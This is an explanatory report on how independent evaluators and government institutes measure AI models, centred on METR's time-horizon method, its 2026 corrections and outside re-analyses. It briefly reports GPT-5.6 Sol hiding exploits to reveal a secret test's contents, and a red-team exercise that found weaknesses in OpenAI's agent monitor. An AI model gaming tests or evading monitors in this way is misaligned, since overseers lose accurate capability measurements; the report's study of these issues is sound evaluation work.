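# How independent evaluators and government institutes check each other's measurements of AI models

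## Who tests AI models from outside, and how a capability figure is made

Third-party evaluation is the testing of an AI model by an organization that did not develop it. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, test their own models before release and publish some of the results. Since about 2023, a small number of non-profits, government institutes and specialist firms have also tested many of the same models. They try to find out, for example, how long a programming task a model can finish without help, how far it can get in breaking into a computer network, or whether its answers to biology questions match those of people with a doctorate in the subject.

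Such tests usually produce a number, which other people then use in their own work. METR (pronounced "meter", short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) found in 2025 that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. *Why donate?*, a METR fundraising page, calls this work "central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative impacts", a fair claim despite its source. Companies also use outside results to decide what safeguards a model needs, and government institutes pass theirs to ministers and officials. A mistake in the number can therefore spread widely before anyone notices it.

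### The evaluators and who pays them

METR is a US non-profit that studies AI agents, meaning models with tools that let them act over many steps, to understand whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Most of its published measurements concern what an agent can do alone at a computer. Nearly all its income comes from donations. Its donors include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, in amounts it calls significant. The UK's AI Security Institute is also a donor, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical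 advice under a contract.

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has an annual budget of £66 million, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of the government's large computers. Its tests cover models' skill in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, their ability to act without supervision, their influence on people, and how easily users can get round their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on two years of work with more than 30 models. In late 2023, the best models almost never completed software tasks that take a person an hour or more, but by mid-2025 the best models succeeded over 40% of the time.

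Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is far smaller. Formerly the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department and focuses on capabilities that bear on national security. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that are still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. It had $10 million in funding in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

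Epoch AI is a non-profit that collects data on AI progress and builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a common scoring rule. Its best-known benchmark, FrontierMath, consists of very hard mathematics problems. The largest donor listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, whose listed grants since June 2022 total about $48 million. Unlike METR, Epoch AI also works for AI companies under contract. It developed FrontierMath with OpenAI, and the two worked together again in 2026 to audit the benchmark's data. Google DeepMind and xAI have hired Epoch AI for model evaluations. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as an industry consultant would, and before taking on a project it asks whether it will keep full editorial control of what it publishes.

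Two more organisations focus more on security than on general measurement. Redwood Research, a donor-funded non-profit in California, studies how to stop an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one of Redwood's attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses. Irregular, a for-profit company, tests how well models carry out cyberattacks, and its clients include AI developers.

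### Access, and what evaluators give up for it

Anyone can test a released model by paying to use its API, the channel through which outside software sends requests to the model. Evaluators also want access before the public release, while a warning can still make a difference. They want a version without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to attempt a hacking task gets the same score as one that can't do it. Developers frequently give CAISI such versions. Evaluators also want the raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers, which can show whether it solved a problem or found the answer key. For its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk.

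Outside evaluators rarely get deeper access. In its *Progress Report* for March to June 2026, METR described using the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how each company used them. UK AISI, though well funded, often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples). It gives this as one reason its results may understate what a determined user could get a model to do.

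METR and both institutes get early access by agreement with the companies, which can withdraw it or attach strict terms. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post that reported the results. The same conditions applied to its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was about confidential information, and that it changed no conclusion or tone because of the review. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers still have to take METR's word for what the review changed, because nobody outside can compare the draft with the published text.

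Rules that protect a company's secrets also mean that fewer of the evaluator's own staff can spot a mistake before publication. METR (2026) explains in a post on confidentiality that only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what a non-public model writes, and that the rest of the organisation refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda".

Evaluators can also have financial and career ties to the AI industry. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR had taken no payment from the leading laboratories for running evaluations, but that it has to compete with them for staff. UK AISI's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It would be hard to staff an evaluator any other way, since few people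 outside the companies know how these systems work. Epoch AI holds part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

Government institutes also face pressure from their own governments, which can withhold an entire report, while a company that controls access can withhold parts of one. The UK government announced the AI Security Institute's stronger focus on security in the same press release as a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The US government has put more direct pressure on its own centre, CAISI. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the White House removed CAISI's newly chosen head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job in April 2026, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI continued testing. *Staff at the US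 center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by November CAISI had no permanent leader and had published nothing further, and that its staff were reporting to the White House.

The evaluators also have ties to one another. UK AISI helps fund METR, its parent ministry has consulted Epoch AI, and Epoch AI and METR built a software benchmark together. When one of them confirms another's figure, the agreement still has value, but the two are not fully independent.

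### What a time horizon is

METR's time horizon is the figure that comes up most often in this field. It expresses a model's ability as a task length, measured by the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

A hypothetical model succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts at tasks that take a skilled person ten minutes, 50 of 100 at two-hour tasks, and about 16 of 100 at eight-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is two hours. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times in five, is a little under 40 minutes.

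Two hours here is a measure of a task's difficulty. The model may finish in a fraction of that time or work for longer, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer in the first week, who will be slower than someone who knows the code.

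### One evaluation from start to finish

Work on the figure begins with the tasks, long before evaluators receive the model. METR's suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a success criterion that a computer can check. The first kind of error, a *task error*, can occur at this stage. The instructions may leave out something the scorer requires, or the scorer may reject a correct solution. METR acknowledges that tasks sometimes need fixing in the middle of an evaluation.

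METR also needs to know how long each task takes a human. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates instead. A mistake in these times, or *human-time error*, shifts the scale on which METR later places every model. METR believes its times are probably too long, since the contractors lack the background that people have in their own jobs. Leaving out failed attempts makes the times shorter, because the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up.

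METR then needs access to the model. For a non-public model, it sets up access controls and handles the quirks of a new API. For a model that anyone can download, it has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of the data, since otherwise the private tasks would leak.

The next step is elicitation, getting the model to perform as well as it can. METR does this on a small "dev set" of tasks, separate from the test tasks, to avoid tuning its set-up to the test. The main decision is the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. A poor choice produces a *scaffold error*, and the figure understates the model's capability. On SWE-bench, a public benchmark of software repairs, UK AISI found that the best scaffolds of late 2024 raised average success by almost 40% over a minimal one. It found that the gap has since narrowed,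 but could not tell whether this was due to the models or the benchmark.

The model then attempts each task in the full set six times, for about a thousand independent runs in all. These should take about a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks and METR has to restart some of them. UK AISI, whose Inspect evaluation software METR also uses, normally makes ten attempts per task. More attempts give a more precise success rate on each task, but they do not make up for having few tasks of a given length, as is the case for long tasks.

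Every run has a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) A failure is a *budget error* if the model would have succeeded with a larger budget. METR checks for budget errors after the runs finish. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported UK AISI's warning in July 2026 that tests with lower budgets may understate what models can do.

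METR also searches the runs for cheating, in which a model scores by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Other language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag more by hand, and several human reviewers then decide which scores to change. Mistakes in either direction are called *scoring errors*, and on long tasks they can outweigh all other sources of error. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test. Its 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours, when METR followed its usual rule and counted the cheating runs as failures. Counting them as successes raised the figure to over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the long tasks. METR doesn't endorse any of the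 three figures. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

After scoring the runs, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%. A *statistical error* can come from a wrong setting in this calculation, such as the one METR corrected in March 2026, or from using the curve to make estimates that the data don't support. METR marks anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and its *Progress Report* for December 2025 to February 2026 described the suite as nearly saturated. Estimates well below 16 hours can also be very uncertain. The estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

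Publication is the last step. METR's policy is to publish a figure once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, sometimes much longer, and some models never get a figure. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were all missing from the chart. The highest point on the chart may therefore not be the best model in existence, even if every figure is accurate.

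### Three ways to check someone else's figure

A second team can check a published figure in three ways, each of which catches different errors. A re-analysis is a new calculation on results that someone else collected. It costs little and needs no access to the model, so outsiders can do it. A re-run has the model attempt the same tasks again, perhaps with another scaffold or a larger budget, and needs access to both the model and the tasks. A replication tests the same claim with different tasks and new results, and takes the most work.

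| Kind of error | Re-analysis | Re-run | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Only by hints, such as strong models failing an easy task | Yes, if the second team inspects the tasks; otherwise the fault repeats | Results may differ, but without pointing to the faulty task |
| Human time | Shows how much the figure depends on the times, not whether they are right | No, the old times carry over | Yes, if the team times people afresh |
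| Scaffold | No | Yes, with a different scaffold | Hard to separate from the change of tasks |
| Budget | Only if the data show which runs hit the limit | Yes, with a larger budget | Hard to separate from the change of tasks |
| Scoring | Only if the data include the scoring decisions or the full record of each run | Yes, if people read the new runs | Partly; a model may cheat less, or differently, on other tasks |
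| Statistics | Yes | Not if the team reuses the calculation | Not if the team reuses the method |

UK AISI's trends report contains both a re-analysis and a replication of METR's work. For the re-analysis, the institute used METR's results to calculate how long open models, which anyone can download, took to match the time horizon of each leading closed model. The lag was at most eight months, though any mistake in METR's tasks or scoring would carry over into that estimate. For the replication, the institute applied METR's method to its own cyber tasks and found that the length of task models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months, close to the seven months METR found for mostly software work. The replication is better evidence that the trend is real, because its tasks and runs were new, but it is weaker evidence for the level of any one figure. The institute relied on expert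 estimates of how long the tasks take people instead of timing anyone, and a flaw in the shared method could have affected both sets of results.

How others can check an evaluator's work depends on what it releases. METR posts its analysis code and raw data, so anyone can redo the statistics. UK AISI's trends report names no models and withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can do little re-analysis. CAISI's assessments since June 2026 are not public. Outsiders have therefore had far more chances to find METR's mistakes than anyone else's, so a longer list of known errors at METR would not by itself mean its measurements are worse.

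## METR's correction of its time horizon figures in March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the last step of its evaluations, the calculation that turns a model's successes and failures into a time horizon. METR had fitted its curves with a setting that made all of them too flat. Correcting the setting lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The mistake did not involve the tasks or the runs.

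### The formula behind a time horizon

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. For a task that takes a skilled person a time t, the predicted chance is:

success probability = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The expression inside it is zero when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The other unknown, β, sets how steep the curve is. A model with a high β succeeds at nearly all tasks shorter than h and fails at nearly all longer ones. If β is close to zero, task length has little effect on the model's chance of success.

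The same formula, rearranged, gives the horizon for any success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so β has no effect and the 50% horizon is h. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which depends on the steepness of the curve as well as on h.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% time horizon on METR's chart in late March 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. A β of about 0.6 fits METR's results for it. Then 1/β is about 1.67, (1/4)^1.67 is about 0.1, and the 80% horizon comes out at about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. Other values of β, with h held at 11 hours 59 minutes, would give a very different picture of the same model:

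| β | 80% time horizon | Chance of success on a 15-minute task | Chance of success on a 30-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 min | 87% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 1 h 11 min | 91% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 2 h 7 min | 96% | 32% |
| 1.0 | 3 h | 98% | 29% |

Two models can thus share a 50% horizon of 12 hours while one has an 80% horizon four times as long as the other's. β matters to anyone who wants to rely on a model for real work, but people usually quote h.

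### How a penalty flattened the curves

METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the pair of values that makes the model's actual results most likely. The suite's roughly 230 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Until 3 March, METR's code maximised a slightly different quantity:

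C × (weighted log-likelihood of the results) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. The β² subtracted from it is a penalty that grows as the curve gets steeper. This technique, called regularization, is meant to stop a fitted curve from following random noise too closely. The higher C is, the less the penalty matters. METR had set C at 10, which was low enough for the penalty to distort the fit. It has since raised C to 100,000, so the penalty is still in the code but has no practical effect.

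The penalty pulled β towards zero. A β of zero would mean that a model does as well on ten-hour tasks as on ten-second ones, which is implausible, and METR acknowledges that pulling β in that direction was "not well motivated".

The penalty made every curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Flattening a curve tilts it around a point set by the task lengths where most of the model's informative results lie. A strong model succeeds at most of the suite, so its success rate at that point is well above 50%, and the flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. A weak model's success rate at that point is below 50%, so the flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% point usually lies at shorter task lengths than the tilting point for both kinds of model, so the penalty generally lowered 80% horizons.

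Two invented models show the size of the effect. The strong one succeeds at 70% of two-hour tasks and the weak one at 30%, and the curve has to pass through that point whatever its slope:

| Model | β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.0 | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Strong, flattened | 0.8 | 5 h 46 min | 1 h 1 min |
| Weak | 1.0 | 51 min | 13 min |
| Weak, flattened | 0.8 | 42 min | 7 min |

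METR's real figures followed the same pattern. The 50% horizons of recent models changed most, by up to 20%. Those of earlier models changed less, though their 80% horizons changed more. Because the mistake raised the figures for the strongest models and lowered them for the weakest, it would have made progress between them look somewhat faster than it was.

The published confidence intervals could not have revealed the mistake in the equation. METR calculates them by repeating the fit many times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts. Each repeat used the same penalty, so the intervals measured only how much the figures varied with the sample.

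### How METR announced the correction

The full entry for 3 March in the update log on METR's time horizon page reads: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." It does not include the size or direction of the changes, or a list of the affected models. METR had added Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to the chart on 20 February, so it replaced its first figures for these two models after 11 days. Someone who had quoted one of those figures could learn from the log that it had changed, but would have needed to check the chart or the data to see by how much.

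METR explained the change on 20 March in a technical note, which gives the equation, the value of C, the direction of the bias and a comparison of every model's figures before and after the fix. The note is thorough and METR volunteered it, but it would have been more useful on the day the figures changed.

The person who found the mistake is not named in the log entry or the note, and could have been a member of staff or an outsider who had downloaded METR's public code and data. If an outsider found it, publishing the code caught an error that METR's own checks had missed for months. If a member of staff found it, the mistake was public without any outside reader reporting it, and open code provides less protection than one might hope.

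### What METR found when it looked for other problems

After one clear mistake, METR wanted to know whether other choices in the calculation were distorting the results. Most of the 20 March note addresses this question, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6. Few tasks in the suite are hard enough to show where that model starts to fail, so its figure depends more on assumptions than any other model's.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
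|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same β for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

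When METR changed the data to count every task under 15 minutes as solved by Opus 4.6, which had actually failed some of them, the model's 50% horizon fell by three hours rather than rising. This happened because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. A failure where the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure at even odds, so a few failures on easy tasks are enough to flatten the whole curve. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at the other end. The failures on short tasks therefore bias the horizon upward, as the penalty did, and the March correction left them in the data.

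METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. Some used curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, and others assumed no fixed shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR then left out one family of tasks at a time and tested how well each method predicted the missing results. The logistic curve with a single β for all models predicted them best. METR arrived at this version by pulling each model's β towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger. Some regularization would therefore have been sensible, but METR had mistakenly pulled β towards zero.

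About 15% of METR's task suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine learning research, and models may have seen the public tasks in training. For most models, excluding these tasks changes the 50% horizon only slightly, usually by 5 to 10% in either direction, but it shortens Claude Opus 4.6's by almost five hours. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had success rates between 0% and 50% on four of the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 solved three of those four every time and the other 86% of the time.

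METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks. Anthropic said it had not, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR also points out that these tasks reward optimisation, at which Opus 4.6 does unusually well elsewhere. That is a plausible explanation for its results, but nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the training data to confirm it. Even if the model was not trained on these tasks, a handful of them accounts for 40% of the most-quoted figure in the field.

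METR is most concerned about errors in its estimates of how long tasks take humans. It estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated, so these errors inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

METR estimated the effect in two ways. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), which adds more noise to the human times, records how the horizon changes, and extends the trend back to zero noise, lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 by 36%. METR warns against relying on that number because the added noise left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and more than doubled it in others. METR can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere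 from 0 to 60%.

Several of these effects are larger than the mistake that prompted the search, and most are in the same direction. On METR's own evidence, the published 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was more likely too high than too low. But at least one outside re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), finds that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons.

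The reasonable alternatives generally keep a model within its confidence interval, but that is little reassurance when the interval is so wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that it ran from 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's David Rein had warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and many readers took this to mean that progress was speeding up. Lee thought it impossible to tell whether the jump was real or a statistical artefact. His caution seems right, given what the note shows about the RE-Bench tasks.

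### The larger revision of January 2026

Five weeks before the correction, METR had changed many of the same figures by much more, and had presented the change as a new version. In Time Horizon 1.1, released on 29 January, METR (2026) added 73 tasks to its suite of 170, removed 15 and updated 53, so it dropped or altered 40% of the original tasks. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human completion time, and 13 both. METR explains that the removed and altered tasks generally had a confusing description, a loophole that a model could easily exploit, or a faulty scorer.

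METR ran 14 models through the new suite. It had also moved to UK AISI's Inspect software, but found that this explained only a small part of the differences. The 50% horizons, in minutes, changed as follows for some of the best-known models:

| Model | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
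| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Time horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend got steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. For the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR hadn't re-tested the oldest models and had to reuse their old figures. All these numbers predate the March correction, so the January table still includes the effect of the penalty.

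METR says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better and thinks the improvement justifies the small change in what the number measures. That view is reasonable. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, and the larger number of long tasks made the intervals narrower. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit dropped from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR didn't publish a breakdown of the changes, so readers can't tell how much of GPT-5's rise from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes came from repairing faulty tasks and how much from adding different ones.

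The new suite also has a weakness in its longest tasks, which determine the figures for the strongest models. It has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The other 26 rely on estimates, which are noisier than measured times, according to the March note.

METR's update log does not include the January revision, though METR announced it in a separate post and kept both sets of figures available. In August 2026, the FAQ on METR's time horizon page still listed GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, which matches the old suite and not the current one.

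### The November 2026 update

More careful statistics could not make up for the lack of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already noted that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and issued its warning about figures above 16 hours. In June, METR was unwilling to endorse any figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated.

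METR published a broader set of measurements on 20 November, in a post whose title ends with the statement that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. They include robustness checks and appendices on how they estimated task difficulty and on time horizon diagnostics. Six weeks earlier, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, had urged people to read time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially as test suites grew to include longer tasks.

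The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites the technology news site The Information, the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

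A working week is more than three times the 12 hours that METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in March, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and January's revision had shown that changing the tasks alone can move a model's horizon by half. The doubling time of about 110 days isn't clear evidence of a further speed-up, because it lies between the 131 days that METR calculated in January for models since 2023 and the 89 days for models since 2024. Both press articles say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but METR's original result, in March 2025, was seven months.

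METR also tested models on work that requires judgment and found them much weaker at it. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's own researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied how AI benchmarks mislead, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

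Such tests partly answer the complaint that time horizons cover only tasks a computer can mark, but they are harder for anyone else to check. An outsider with METR's code and data could have found the faulty penalty by reading one line of the calculation and rerunning it. To check whether an evaluation designed by a model is really useless, the outsider would need to see the design and find other experts to judge it.

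## Outside analysts recompute METR's published data

Statisticians, forecasters and bloggers have used METR's open code and data to refit its curves with their own methods. Most agree with METR that time horizons have grown exponentially so far, but they are much less confident in the individual figures, in what the minutes and hours mean, and in forecasts based on the trend.

### What the public data contain

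The analysts work from a table with one row for each attempt by an AI model at a task. Each row lists the model, the task, the attempt, whether it succeeded, and how long the task takes a human. METR also releases each task's family and whether the human time was measured or estimated. With METR's code, an outsider can recompute every curve, drop groups of tasks, change the weights or try another formula.

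METR keeps the texts and solutions of most tasks private so that companies cannot train their models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking those tasks for faults. The published table gives only one human completion time per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, so the time listed is an expert's estimate.

The task descriptions allow some indirect checks. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), looked at HCAST, the set of software tasks that made up most of the tasks longer than one minute in METR's original suite. He matched 35 of its 46 task families with METR's ratings of how likely models were to have seen them in training. Eleven families had public solutions, and another ten had public task texts. This shows only that models could have memorised answers. METR later compared public and private tasks and found little sign of memorisation for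 most models.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models. Outsiders can test this with item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that uses right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. METR drew on this method in its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), but used human time in place of an estimated difficulty. An analyst can estimate each task's difficulty from METR's results and compare it with the human time.

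Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, did this in October 2026 for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve that can be steep in one place and flat in another but never falls:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here t is the human time, α is the AI model's ability, f is the spline, and the slope β is the same for every AI model. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, had written that a spline would be better than the logistic curve but that METR had too few tasks to fit one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried a separate spline for each AI model, but these did no better than the straight line. Nguyen and Fithian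 dealt with the shortage of tasks by fitting one spline to all 26 models together.

Their second, more elaborate version lets each task's difficulty differ from what its human completion time and task family would suggest. It also accounts for similarity between a model's repeated attempts at the same task. If those attempts were independent, all of them should have the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. An evaluator therefore learns much less from six attempts at one task than from attempts at six different tasks.

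The fitted spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. The AI models found a task that takes a person 25 minutes barely harder than one that takes three. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The flat stretch affects models of the GPT-4 generation most. For six of them, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the spline gives substantially different figures from METR's, some outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the methods give nearly the same figures.

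To check that the new curves were not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of the new curves were more accurate than the straight line on all twelve measures, though for most AI models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

This analysis mostly supports METR's chart. When the two statisticians plotted rescaled values of the abilities α in place of the time horizons, the result matched METR's published figures almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's figures therefore space the models out much as their overall test performance does. The conversion into human minutes is the weak point, at least in the flat stretch.

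*BRIDGE* (2026), which also applies item-response theory to METR's data, reports a strong straight-line relation between human time and difficulty, with human time accounting for 81% of the variation in difficulty. The two findings are compatible because the tasks range from seconds to 30 hours, and a flat stretch in the middle of such a wide range hardly weakens the overall correlation. A reader of shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a critical LessWrong post, reran METR's code without the shortest tasks and got a similar result. The slope relating human time to average success hardly changed, but R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51. shash42 had guessed that the line would become almost vertical, and accepted the correction.

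### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats the human times as exact. On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a re-analysis that carries the uncertainty in these times through to the horizons and doubling times. It covers tasks that had only a few human attempts, that people failed, or whose times were estimated. AI wrote practically all of the code, which ErnestScribbler has made public along with its documentation.

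The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The largest effect came from assuming that METR's testers as a group were unusually fast or slow, by as much as individual testers typically differ from one another. That would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a published horizon of 12 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

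An error that affects all the human times equally leaves the doubling time alone, because it multiplies every horizon by the same amount. An error that grows with the length of the task does not. Suppose that METR's figures for two models released a year apart are 30 minutes and 4 hours:

| Supposed error in the human times | True horizon, first model | True horizon, second model | True doubling time |
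|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 min | 4 h | 4 months |
| All times too short by a factor of 2.3 | 1 h 9 min | 9 h 12 min | 4 months |
| Only the long tasks' times too long by a factor of 2 | 30 min | 2 h | 6 months |
| Only the long tasks' times too short by a factor of 2 | 30 min | 8 h | 3 months |

The last row could be true if METR gave the harder tasks to its more skilled testers. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for the missing data. The third row could be true if experts overestimated how long the long tasks take. Kwa reported that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, had a similar worry that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

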